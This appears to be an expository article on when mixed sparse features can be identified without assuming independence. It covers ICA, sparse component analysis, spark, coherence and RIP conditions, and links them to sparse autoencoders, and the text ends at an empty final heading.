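# Identifying mixed sparse features without assuming that they are independent

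## The mixing problem and what independence contributes

Blind source separation is the task of recovering hidden signals from observations that are weighted sums of them, with unknown weights. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the example of two people talking at once in a room where two microphones each record a blend of both voices. The same problem arises in brain recordings and in the internal activations of neural networks, where the hidden signals are features of the input, such as whether a text mentions Paris. Since the early 1990s, the usual way to make the problem solvable has been to assume that the hidden signals are statistically independent. Many are not. For example, a text that mentions Paris is more likely than most to mention France. Another body of theory drops independence and instead assumes that few of the hidden signals are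 active at any one moment.

### One equation, two unknowns

In its simplest form the model is

x = As.

Here x is a vector of d observed numbers, s is a vector of m hidden activations, and A is a d × m matrix. Each column of A is an atom, the direction along which one feature contributes to x. A is the dictionary (older papers call it the mixing matrix), and s is the code of the sample x. The N samples in a data set share one dictionary, but each has its own code.

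Take the matrix that Hyvärinen and Oja use, with atoms (2, 2) and (3, 1). The code (1, 2) produces

1·(2, 2) + 2·(3, 1) = (8, 4).

An observer who sees only data points such as (8, 4) cannot determine the length or sign of the atoms. Doubling the first atom to (4, 4) and halving its activation still gives (8, 4), as does flipping the signs of both the atom and its activation. The data also don't determine the order of the features. Both ambiguities are harmless in most applications, so researchers call a dictionary identifiable if the data determine it up to the order and scale of its atoms.

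A much worse ambiguity remains. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

x = As = (AM)(M⁻¹s).

The atoms (2, 2) and (5, 3) with the code (−1, 2) also give (8, 4). The second new atom is the sum of the two old ones. The same replacement works for every sample, so more data will not show which pair is the true one. To tell them apart, we need an assumption that the true pair satisfies and the remixed pair does not.

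Several assumptions could serve this purpose. In *Sparseness Theorems and Sparse Representation of Signals* (2004), Georgiev and Cichocki considered three for the same factorisation: independent sources, sources with as many zeros as possible, and nonnegative values throughout. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) adds sources confined to a bounded geometric set and sources whose dependencies form a tree. Independence has the longest track record and the cleanest theorems.

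### What independence proves

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the value of one source carries no information about the others. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that under this assumption, with as many features as dimensions, an invertible A is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the result extends to fewer features than dimensions if A has full rank.

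The proof uses the older Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose another dictionary explains the same data with independent sources r. Each entry of r is then a weighted sum of the entries of s, so by the theorem no non-Gaussian entry of s can appear in two of them. If s has only one Gaussian entry, it cannot appear in two of them either, because it would be the only source they share and would make them correlated. Each entry of r is therefore a rescaled entry of s.

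Gaussian sources are a problem because, when scaled to unit variance, they form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Uniformly distributed sources instead fill a square, which A turns into a parallelogram whose edges run along the atoms. With the matrix above, a plot of the data would show edges along (2, 2) and (3, 1).

Practical algorithms usually first whiten the data, centring and rescaling it until its coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If the sources are also uncorrelated, only a rotation remains unknown. The algorithm then looks for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

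### More features than dimensions

A dictionary with m > d is called overcomplete, or underdetermined in signal processing. Its atoms and codes need separate treatment, because knowing the atoms does not determine the codes. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Every code of the form (t, t, 1 − t) then produces the observation (1, 1), including (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (½, ½, ½). Knowing how the sources are distributed may make some of these codes more likely than others, but independence does not determine which one produced the observation.

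The atoms can survive all the same. If no source is Gaussian, Wang and Seigal report, an overcomplete dictionary is identifiable from independent sources exactly when no two atoms lie on the same line. Two Gaussian sources destroy identifiability, as they do in the square case. The open case was a single Gaussian source, which Wang and Seigal settle with a condition on the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ built from the atoms: no weighted sum of them may equal bbᵀ for a vector b that points along none of the atoms. The three atoms above fail this test, since b = (1, 2) satisfies

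bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

Wang and Seigal give an example of independent sources, one of them Gaussian, for which a dictionary with (1, 2) in place of (1, 1) produces the same data. For almost every A, the condition holds when m is at most d(d − 1)/2 and fails when m exceeds this limit by more than one. With d = 768 the limit is 294,528 atoms, so a large number of features is not in itself an obstacle. The assumption that the features are independent is more doubtful.

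### Two correlated sources

Suppose two features have the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), so x equals s, and each feature is either off (0) or on (1). In 1,000 samples, both are on 64 times, each is on alone 36 times, and both are off 864 times. Each feature is therefore on in a tenth of the samples. If they were independent, both would be on about 10 times instead of 64. Their correlation is 0.6.

Now run ICA. Many ICA methods, as Hyvärinen and Oja explain, constrain their estimates to be uncorrelated, because independent sources always are. For uncorrelated outputs of unit variance, the estimated dictionary B must satisfy BBᵀ = Cov(x), and Cov(x) is proportional to

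| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.6 | 1 |

The true atoms give a BBᵀ with zeros off the diagonal however they are scaled, so the constraint excludes them. The directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) satisfy it, but each is about 18 degrees off. The directions (1, 0) and (3, 5) also satisfy it, but the first is exact and the second is off by 31 degrees. A larger sample would not help, because the error comes from the assumption and not from noise.

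*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows how far independence can be weakened before a square A is no longer identifiable. Two sources are mean independent if knowing one doesn't change the expected value of the other, though it may change the spread. Mean independence between every pair of sources is enough to identify A, given some conditions that exclude special cases. If even one pair lacks it, the higher-order statistics that ICA uses no longer determine A in general. The paper's simulations also show that assuming full independence can make estimates worse. But mean-independent sources are still uncorrelated, so this weaker assumption doesn't help with the two features above. The limit applies to weaker versions of independence, and a different kind of assumption might still identify A.

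Sparsity is such an assumption, and the example shows why it might work. Of the 136 samples with any feature on, 72 have only one on, and each of those lies exactly along a true atom. If activations also varied in strength, the samples with both features on would spread out over the plane, while those with one feature on would still lie on two lines. Georgiev and Cichocki formalize this by proving that A is identifiable if every feature appears alone in at least two samples and no sample with several active features is a multiple of any other sample. The theorem makes no assumption about how the features correlate.

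### Sparse codes and sparse mixing

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and its support is the set of features whose entries are nonzero. Sparse component analysis (SCA) is source separation that assumes the codes are sparse.

Recent ICA papers also use "sparsity" to describe the mixing rather than the sources. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the sources are independent and that A has many zeros, but allows all the sources to be Gaussian. Replacing A by AU, where U is a rotation, leaves the covariance of the data, AAᵀ, unchanged but usually turns zeros into nonzero entries. Searching for the A with the fewest nonzero entries can therefore identify the true one. One condition, which Ng and colleagues prove is necessary for this approach, is that the sets of observed variables influenced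 by any two sources differ in more than one variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) also assumes independent sources and applies a related condition to nonlinear mixtures. For each source, there must be some set of observed variables that have only that source in common.

A sparse A means that each feature affects few coordinates of x, whereas a sparse s means that few features are active in each sample. Either can hold without the other. Rotating the coordinate system of x removes the zeros in A but does not change s. A sparse s is the easier assumption to defend in a neural network, because single neurons often respond to several features.

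### Superposition, and why text features co-occur

A neural network stores features in superposition when it has more features than dimensions and stores them along directions that are not all at right angles. The definition used in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy. The paper's smallest example puts two on/off features into a single number, x = s₁ − s₂. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second errs only when both are on. If the features are independent and each is on a tenth of the time, this decoder explains 89% of each feature's variance, and this share rises as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder explains 50% however rare they are.

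Researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to estimate the features of a trained network. An encoder turns each d-dimensional activation vector x into a code with m entries, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies the code by a learned dictionary and adds a constant vector. Training reduces the squared difference between the decoder's output and x. The popular TopK variant keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), a typical SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M has d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40.

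The features that such a network might store are far from independent. Some features imply others. For example, a passage about Lyon is normally also about France. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found 114,762 such parent–child pairs among the features of one SAE with 131,072 atoms, including pairs that form a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Other features share a topic without either implying the other. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon involves tennis, both players, a championship and England at once. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) measured co-occurrence among the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus, leaving out function words. They found that the correlations among the months form a cycle and that "Christmas" tends to occur with "December".

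Prieto and colleagues observe that most work on superposition treats features as sparse and uncorrelated, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still assumes independent, identically distributed features in its analysis of what SAEs recover. Peng and colleagues note that if two features always occur together, no method can separate them from the data alone. Many co-occurrence patterns fall between that extreme and independence, and in some of them sparsity is enough to separate the features.

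### Three questions about recovery

Asking whether the features can be recovered from x = As runs together three questions with different answers.

- **Is the code unique for a known dictionary?** Given A, an observation may have one k-sparse code or several. Compressed sensing studies this case, and the answer depends on how few atoms can be linearly dependent. For networks, as *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) remarks, a known A is unrealistic.
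- **Is the dictionary unique given the data?** Two different sets of atoms might both explain every sample with k-sparse codes.
- **Does an algorithm find it?** A unique answer may exist and still be out of reach for a given training procedure and a given amount of computing.

A positive answer to one of these questions does not imply a positive answer to the others. Overcomplete ICA can identify the dictionary without determining the codes. Conversely, when two features always fire together, their activations may be recoverable if their atoms are already known, but the atoms cannot be identified from the data alone.

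Nelson and colleagues prove that an SAE's dictionary does not always determine its codes, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but choose different active features. They also trained SAEs on artificial data generated from a known dictionary of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Separate runs of one variant, which allows negative activations, learned similar atoms, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935 after matching. The sets of active features their encoders chose for the same inputs overlapped far less, at 0.487 on a scale where 1 means identical. When they replaced the encoders with a standard sparse-coding algorithm and kept the learned dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders rather than the atoms.

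## When the code is unique for known directions

Suppose an observer knows the dictionary A and looks for a code with at most k active features that produces an observation x. The conditions on A and k that make this code unique are stricter if uniqueness must hold for every sparse code than if it must hold for almost every one. Correlations between the features do not affect whether uniqueness holds for every sparse code.

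### A union of subspaces

The observations from a support of k features are weighted sums of its k atoms. If those atoms are linearly independent, the sums fill a k-dimensional subspace, which is a line through the origin for k = 1 and a plane for k = 2. Each support gives its own subspace, and there are C(m, k) ways to choose k features out of m, so all k-sparse data lie in a union of at most C(m, k) subspaces. Four features with k = 2 give six planes. A typical SAE with 4,096 atoms and 40 active features gives about 3 × 10⁹⁶ subspaces.

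A union of subspaces is not a subspace. If one code uses features 1 and 2 and another uses features 3 and 4, their sum has four active features and falls outside the set of 2-sparse codes. The usual linear algebra tests therefore don't apply directly.

*Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces* (Lu and Do, 2008) deals with this difficulty in a more general setting. Classical sampling theory reconstructs a continuous signal from a list of measurements by assuming that the signal lies in one known subspace, such as the signals with no frequency above a given limit. Many signals don't fit that assumption. A radar return, for example, is a sum of echoes of a known pulse with unknown delays and strengths. For each set of delays, the possible returns form a different subspace.

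In Lu and Do's framework, a sampling operator is a linear map from signals to lists of numbers. In the equation x = As, we can treat the code s as the signal and A as the operator. Each of the d coordinates of x is then one measurement of s, a weighted sum of the m activations. An observer can recover a k-sparse code from x if different k-sparse codes always give different observations, that is, if A is one-to-one on these codes.

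### Why every code needs 2k dimensions

Suppose two different k-sparse codes s and s′ collide, so that As = As′. Their difference y = s − s′ is nonzero, satisfies Ay = 0, and lies in the sum of two subspaces, one containing s and the other s′. Conversely, any nonzero y in such a sum with Ay = 0 is the difference of two codes that collide. Lu and Do prove the resulting criterion in a companion paper, *A theory for sampling signals from a union of subspaces* (2008). A linear map is one-to-one on a union of subspaces exactly when it is one-to-one on the sum of every pair of them. Each sum is itself a subspace, so linear algebra can be used to check the condition.

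A linear map to d numbers can't be one-to-one on a subspace with more than d dimensions. For k-sparse codes, the sum of the subspaces for two supports is largest when the supports share no features, and it then has 2k dimensions. Uniqueness therefore requires d ≥ 2k, provided there are at least 2k features.

The number 2k equals the number of unknowns, k positions and k strengths, only by coincidence. Lu and Do give an example in which the number of measurements needed differs from the number of unknowns. A signal made of three quadratic pieces has 11 free parameters, nine coefficients and two breakpoints. The difference between two such signals can have five pieces, so telling all such signals apart takes 15 measurements.

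Some dictionaries fail even when d ≥ 2k, since codes that use two parallel atoms can produce the same vector however large d is. Lu and Do showed that the maps that work are dense, so there is one arbitrarily close to any map that fails. *Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) proves the stronger result that, for finite unions, the maps that fail have measure zero. So if A is drawn at random from a continuous distribution and d ≥ 2k, every k-sparse code is unique with probability one.

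The number of features does not appear in this condition. In principle, 80 dimensions are enough for 40-sparse codes over a million features, though noise makes this much less useful in practice.

### Why almost every code needs only k + 1

With fewer than 2k dimensions, some codes must collide. Take four atoms in three dimensions:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (1, 1, −1).

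Both a₁ + a₂ and a₃ + a₄ equal (1, 1, 0). An observer who sees (1, 1, 0) can't tell whether features 1 and 2 are on or features 3 and 4 are.

However, this affects few codes. When features 1 and 2 are active with strengths p and q, the observation is (p, q, 0). Every point in the plane of a₃ and a₄ has equal first and second coordinates, so that plane meets the plane of a₁ and a₂ only along the line p = q. The other four planes give no other codes for these observations. If the strengths vary continuously, they are equal with probability zero, so the observation almost always has only one 2-sparse code.

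Blumensath and Davies prove more generally that if d is more than k but less than 2k, almost every linear map is one-to-one on almost all k-sparse codes. In a space of at least k + 1 dimensions, two k-dimensional subspaces coincide only in special arrangements. Otherwise they meet in a subspace of lower dimension, which has no volume in either of them. If d = k, each subspace fills the whole space, so every observation has many codes.

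So 40 active features need 80 dimensions for every code to be unique, but only 41 for almost every code to be unique. The weaker guarantee depends on strengths that vary continuously. If the four features above were either on or off, features 1 and 2 would have equal strengths whenever both were on, and the observation would be ambiguous. Noise can also make a unique code ambiguous. The observation (1.01, 1, 0) has a unique 2-sparse code, but an error of 0.01 in the first coordinate can turn it into (1, 1, 0), which has two.

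The collision would disappear if features 3 and 4 never fired together, because the second code would then never occur. Lu and Do's criterion applies to whichever subspaces are in the union, regardless of how often each one occurs. Knowing that some combinations are impossible can only help an observer.

### Spark: the exact condition

The criterion turns into a simple condition on the atoms. The difference of two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, and every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries is such a difference. So A is one-to-one on k-sparse codes exactly when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The spark of A is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, so the condition is

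spark(A) > 2k.

The four atoms above have spark 4, because any three of them are independent. Only 1-sparse codes are therefore sure to be unique.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, which again gives d ≥ 2k. It can be much smaller. In four dimensions, take the four coordinate directions together with

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

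The first two of these add up to (1, 0, 1, 0), and so do the first and third coordinate directions. Two different 2-sparse codes therefore produce the same vector, even though d = 2k with k = 2.

The spark also limits how sparse an alternative code can be. If two different codes give the same observation, their difference has at least spark(A) nonzero entries, so together they use at least that many atoms. A random dictionary has spark d + 1 with probability one. In 768 dimensions, if an observation is built from 40 atoms of such a dictionary, any other code for it uses at least 729 atoms.

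Checking the spark is hard. Testing every set of 80 atoms out of 4,096 would take about 10¹⁷⁰ tests. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that the problem is NP-hard. Researchers had long asserted this, mostly without proving the general case. The proof turns a graph into a matrix with one column for each edge. For r > 4, the matrix has a minimal dependent set of r(r − 1)/2 columns exactly when the graph contains r vertices all joined to one another. A fast method for computing the spark would therefore find such groups quickly, which no known algorithm can do in general. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular dictionary may be easier.

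### Coherence: a cheap but weak test

A cheaper test uses only the angles between atoms. Scale every atom to unit length, and let μ be the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Suppose p atoms are dependent, so that c₁a₁ + … + c_p a_p = 0, and let c₁ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of this equation with a₁ gives

|c₁| = |c₂⟨a₂, a₁⟩ + … + c_p⟨a_p, a₁⟩| ≤ (p − 1) μ |c₁|.

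Therefore p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is at least this large, and every k-sparse code is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

*The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) credits Donoho and Huo with first establishing this for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen with extending it to all dictionaries. The inequality has to be strict. The four unit vectors from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners have coherence 1/3, so the threshold is 2. They add up to zero, so a₁ + a₂ = −a₃ − a₄, and uniqueness fails at k = 2.

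For 4,096 atoms the test needs about 8.4 million inner products, which a computer finishes almost at once. The drawback is that it proves very little when there are many features. Tropp quotes a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

With d = 768 and m = 4,096, the lower bound on coherence is 0.033, so no dictionary of that size can pass the test for k above 15. Random dictionaries typically have a coherence of about 0.19, so the test covers only two or three active features. Yet their spark is 769, which means every code with up to 384 active features is unique.

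Once m is at least 2d, the coherence is at least of order 1/√d, so the test can't guarantee uniqueness for k much larger than √d. Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei (2011), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets*, call this the square-root bottleneck. They raise the limit on k by up to a factor of two for dictionaries that split into two parts with low coherence inside each part. For some dictionaries, uniqueness does fail at k = √d. When d is a perfect square, a comb of √d evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of √d sine waves, so a dictionary of spikes and waves has two codes for it. The collision in four dimensions is this example with d = 4.

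### Stability and the restricted isometry property

With noisy observations, uniqueness is not enough, because two different codes may give observations that are almost the same. Lu and Do call sampling stable if there are constants α > 0 and β < ∞ such that

α‖s − s′‖² ≤ ‖As − As′‖² ≤ β‖s − s′‖²

for every pair of codes in the union. The lower constant keeps the observations of different codes apart. The upper one ensures that a small change in the code makes only a small change in the observation. As with uniqueness, it is enough to check the sum of every pair of subspaces. For sparse codes, the best α and β are the smallest and largest squared singular values among all the matrices formed by 2k atoms.

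For k = 1 and unit atoms, they are 1 − μ and 1 + μ. If the two closest atoms are 10 degrees apart, α is 0.015. Two codes at distance 1 can then give observations only 0.12 apart, and recovery can magnify an error in x about eightfold.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) expresses the same idea with a single constant. The constant δ₂ₖ is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖y‖² ≤ ‖Ay‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖y‖²

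for every y with at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ₂ₖ < 1, all k-sparse codes are unique. There is also a bound on the error. Suppose the noise has length at most ε, and the observer picks the sparsest code that reproduces x to within ε. Giryes and Elad (2013), in *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*, give the distance from that code to the true one as at most

2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ).

The coherence test gives an easily computed bound on the same constant. The matrix of inner products between 2k unit atoms has ones on the diagonal and entries of magnitude at most μ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues lie within (2k − 1)μ of 1. Therefore δ₂ₖ ≤ (2k − 1)μ, and this bound is below 1 exactly when k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

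Tillmann and Pfetsch also prove that it is NP-hard to compute δ₂ₖ or to verify that a matrix satisfies the RIP with a given constant. Random matrices with enough rows have good constants with high probability, but there is no efficient general way to confirm this for a particular dictionary, such as one learned by a network.

| Condition | What it guarantees for k-sparse codes | Cost of checking |
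|---|---|---|
| spark(A) > 2k | Uniqueness (exact condition), with no figure for noise | NP-hard |
| k < ½(1 + 1/μ) | Uniqueness and a bound on the effect of noise, but only for small k | m(m − 1)/2 inner products |
| δ₂ₖ < 1 | Uniqueness and an error of at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) | NP-hard |

These are still the standard conditions, and Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, devotes much of a chapter to them.

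The number of features affects stability, though not uniqueness. Adding features to a space of fixed dimension adds subspaces, and eventually some of them come close together. Blumensath and Davies prove that keeping α and β fixed requires d to grow at least with the logarithm of the number of subspaces. For sparse codes, d must be at least k ln(m/k) divided by a factor that depends on α, β and, weakly, k. Random Gaussian matrices achieve stability with high probability once d is a large enough multiple of k ln(m/k).

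Dependence between features, which ICA would have to assume away, can reduce this requirement. Blumensath and Davies consider features arranged in a binary tree, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Music, jazz and John Coltrane form a chain of this kind. The number of possible supports is at most (2e)ᵏ/(k + 1), however many features the tree contains, and the number of dimensions needed for stability no longer depends on m. Any two supports also share the root, so uniqueness requires only 2k − 1 dimensions instead of 2k.

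### Random supports

The coherence test covers the worst combination of features and strengths. Tropp asked how much larger k can be if the combination is random. The atoms must be spread evenly over the space, with AAᵀ = (m/d)I, but their coherence can be as large as a constant divided by log m, which is a much weaker requirement than a coherence near 1/√d. The active set of k atoms is drawn uniformly at random, with k at most a constant times d/log m, and the strengths come from a continuous distribution. For all but a fraction of order 1/m of the possible active sets, the code is the unique sparsest one with probability one over the strengths.

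The limit on k is now nearly proportional to d instead of its square root. For d = 768 and m = 4,096, d/ln m is about 92. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this value, so it describes how the limit on k scales but does not give a usable number.

The gain comes from the same geometry as in the three-dimensional example. Two sets of atoms cause some collision whenever their subspaces meet. A code with random strengths is ambiguous only if one subspace contains the other, which is much rarer. The comb of spikes, for example, is ambiguous only because its spikes are evenly spaced and equally strong.

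Blumensath and Davies's result needs only k + 1 dimensions and doesn't assume random supports, but it holds for almost all dictionaries, so a particular one may be an exception. Tropp's theorem applies to a fixed dictionary and uses two easily computed quantities, the dictionary's evenness and coherence, but it requires an assumption about the supports.

That assumption is close to independence, which sparsity was supposed to replace. If every set of k features is equally likely, each feature is active in k/m of the samples and any two are active together in about (k/m)² of them, as if they were independent. Features of text are not independent. Suppose the atoms of twelve related features lie in an eight-dimensional subspace, so that any nine of them are linearly dependent. Uniformly random supports of 40 features out of 4,096 would include nine of the twelve less than once in 10¹⁶ samples.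 But passages about their common topic might regularly include nine at once, and the codes of those passages would not be unique.

There are two partial ways around this. Kuppinger and colleagues show that for some dictionaries the supports need to be random over only one part of the dictionary, and they identify that part. Tropp also has a result that doesn't need random supports, only linearly independent active atoms and continuously varying strengths. If the coherence is at most 1/√d and k is at most d/3, every other code with k atoms shares at least half of them with the true one, so the observer may get some of the active features wrong but not most of them. The coherence condition is strict, though. In 768 dimensions the limit is 0.036, about a fifth of the coherence of a random dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

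### Features that occupy several dimensions

Some features may not fit on a single line. The month of the year, for instance, might need a plane, with each month at a different angle. The feature's atoms then form a group that is active or inactive as a whole.

In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2008) analyse this case for known groups. A code is block k-sparse if its nonzero entries fall in at most k groups. By the same argument as before, every block k-sparse code is unique exactly when A sends no nonzero block 2k-sparse vector to zero. The atoms of any 2k groups must therefore be linearly independent, but atoms spread over more groups can be linearly dependent without breaking uniqueness.

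Their example has six atoms in four dimensions, in the groups {a₁, a₂}, {a₃, a₄} and {a₅, a₆}. Before scaling to unit length, the atoms are

a₁ = (−1, 0, 0, 0), a₂ = (1, 2, 3, 1), a₃ = (0, −1, 0, 0),

a₄ = (0, 0, −1, 0), a₅ = (0, 0, 0, −1), a₆ = (1, 3, 1, 1).

Both a₃ + a₆ and a₂ + 2a₄ equal (1, 2, 1, 1), so a 2-sparse code is not always unique. If only one group is active at a time, neither of these codes can occur, because a₃ and a₆ belong to different groups, and so do a₂ and a₄. The four atoms of any two groups are linearly independent, so every code with one active group is unique.

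The block RIP is the RIP restricted to block-sparse vectors. With the atoms scaled to unit length, Eldar and Mishali find an ordinary constant of 0.866 for vectors with two nonzero entries. This is the cosine between a₃ and a₆, which are in different groups. For vectors confined to one group, they find a block constant of 0.289, which is the largest cosine between two atoms in the same group. For vectors with four nonzero entries, no ordinary constant below 1 exists, because of the collision. If the four entries must fill two groups, a constant of 0.966 is enough for the lower bound, which makes the code unique but leaves only a thin margin against noise.

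The grouping reduces the number of subspaces, from 15 planes to three in this example, which leaves fewer ways for them to collide. One active group of two atoms still requires four dimensions, the same as two separate features. Eldar and Mishali also apply the model to several samples that share a support, treating one feature's activations across those samples as a group.

This depends on knowing which atoms belong together. If the observer divided the same six atoms into {a₂, a₄}, {a₃, a₆} and {a₁, a₅}, the collision would occur again even if only one group were active at a time.

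### Dependent atoms within a group

A group can also contain more atoms than its subspace has dimensions, as when the atoms for the twelve months all lie in one plane. The code is then no longer unique, but some of the information in it can still be recovered.

Let one group consist of the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and another of the single atom (0, 0, 1). The observation (1, 1, 0) must come entirely from the first group. That group's atoms are those of the earlier two-dimensional example with a zero as the third coordinate, so infinitely many codes within the group still fit. The observer knows which group is active and what vector it contributes, but not which atoms make up that vector.

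In general, each group's contribution is uniquely determined for every block k-sparse code if, for any 2k groups, the dimension of their joint span equals the sum of the dimensions of their separate spans. Otherwise, some nonzero contributions from those groups add up to zero. Putting up to k of these contributions in one code and the negatives of the rest in another gives two different codes for the same vector. Determining the strengths of individual atoms also requires the atoms within each group to be linearly independent.

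Anastasio and Cabrelli (2009), in *Sampling in a Union of Frame Generated Subspaces*, prove the corresponding result for sampling in general. They describe each subspace by spanning vectors that may be linearly dependent. Sampling is one-to-one on the subspace exactly when the rank of the measurements of those vectors equals the subspace's dimension, however many vectors there are. Equivalently, sampling sends a code to zero only if the code already represents the zero signal.

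Giryes and Elad compared recovering a signal with recovering its code. They built signals of 1,000 numbers from a dictionary of 2,000 atoms, half of which were each a combination of three atoms from the other half. They compressed each signal into fewer measurements with a random matrix, then used a standard convex method to search for a sparse code. The combined map from codes to measurements had spark 4, so uniqueness was guaranteed only for codes with a single active atom. Over 100 trials at each setting, the method almost never found the code that had generated the signal, but in most cases it recovered the signal itself.

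## Finding the directions from planes in the data

If the dictionary is also unknown, the observer has only the samples. But because the samples are sparse, each one lies in the subspace spanned by its few active atoms. With enough samples, these subspaces can be identified, and the atoms lie along the lines where they intersect. Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki make this argument in *Blind source separation and sparse component analysis of overcomplete mixtures* (2004) and *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures* (2005).

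### Repeated directions

The easiest case is when every feature is sometimes active alone. For this case, Georgiev and Cichocki turn their theorem described earlier into an algorithm that discards zero samples, scales the rest to unit length and groups those that are equal up to sign. Under the theorem's conditions, every group with more than one member gives an atom, because only samples with a single active feature share a direction. The number of such groups equals the number of features, m, so the observer does not need to know m in advance.

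They tried it on three landscape photographs, mixed with a 3 × 3 matrix A that has two atoms only about 4 degrees apart. Few pixels in a photograph are zero, so they first applied a wavelet transform, which makes most of the fine-detail coefficients nearly zero. Because the transform is linear, it leaves A unchanged. One row of 320 coefficients was enough to recover A precisely.

A second theorem by Georgiev and Cichocki allows samples with several active features to share a direction too, as long as each such direction occurs in fewer samples than the rarest atom does alone. The two correlated on/off features from the earlier example break this condition. Each is on alone 36 times, but both are on together 64 times, so the most common direction in the data is the sum of the two atoms. If the features' strengths varied continuously, the samples with both features on would point in many different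 directions, and the correlation would not break the condition.

### From lines to hyperplanes

Some features may never be active alone, so the 2004 and 2005 papers allow up to d − 1 active features in every sample. The atoms of d − 1 features span a hyperplane, a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space. When d = 3, this is a plane. There are C(m, d − 1) ways to choose d − 1 of the m features, so every sample lies on at least one of C(m, d − 1) hyperplanes. Each atom lies on C(m − 1, d − 2) of them, one for each choice of the other d − 2 features.

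Eqlimi, Makkiabadi and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Underdetermined Source Recovery Algorithm based on k-Sparse Component Analysis*, restate the conditions of the theorem in full:

1. Any d atoms are linearly independent.
2. Every code has at most d − 1 nonzero entries.
3. For every set of d − 1 features, there are at least d samples with no active feature outside the set, and any d − 1 of these samples are linearly independent.

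According to the theorem, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its atoms. Condition 3 requires too few samples for this to hold, at least in unlucky cases, but the geometric argument is sound.

A companion theorem shows that if A satisfies condition 1, almost every point on the hyperplanes has only one code with at most d − 1 active features. This is consistent with the earlier result for k + 1 dimensions.

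### Four atoms in three dimensions

Take the four atoms used earlier,

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (1, 1, −1),

with at most two features active in each sample. These atoms satisfy condition 1. The six pairs of features give six planes:

| Active features | Plane | Normal vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₃ = 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 and 3 | x₂ = 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ = 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
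| 1 and 4 | x₂ + x₃ = 0 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 2 and 4 | x₁ + x₃ = 0 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 3 and 4 | x₁ = x₂ | (1, −1, 0) |

Suppose an observer has found these planes from the samples but doesn't know which features produced them. Any two of the planes meet in a line, and three planes meet along each atom. For example, a₄ lies on x₂ + x₃ = 0, x₁ + x₃ = 0 and x₁ = x₂. The planes also meet along three other lines, in the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), but only two planes contain each of these. The observer can therefore identify the atoms as the four lines that lie on three planes. The other three lines are the exceptions in the theorem about codes, since a point on any of them has two different 2-sparse codes.

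An algorithm can find the atoms from the normal vectors. The planes through a₄ have the normals (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). All three are perpendicular to a₄, so they lie in a single plane whose normal is a₄. The second step is thus the same kind of problem as the first, with the normals in place of the samples. This step does not need every hyperplane through an atom. *An Efficient k-SCA Based Unerdetermined Channel Identification Algorithm for Online Applications* (Eqlimi and Makkiabadi, 2015) estimates each atom from as few as d hyperplanes.

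### What the conditions ask of the features

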